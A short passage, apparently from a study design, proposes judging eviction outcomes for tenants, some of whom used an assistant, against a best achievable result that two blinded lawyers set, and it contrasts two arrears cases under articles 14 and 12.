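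A fairer way to use results is to compare each one with the best the tenant could reasonably have hoped for. Two lawyers read the file and write down that best result, without knowing the outcome or whether the tenant used an assistant. A tenant two months in arrears who negotiates three more weeks and leaves without a court judgment has lost the home but done about as well as article 14 allowed. A tenant one month in arrears who accepts the same deal has given up a home that article 12 protected, even though no court recorded a loss.
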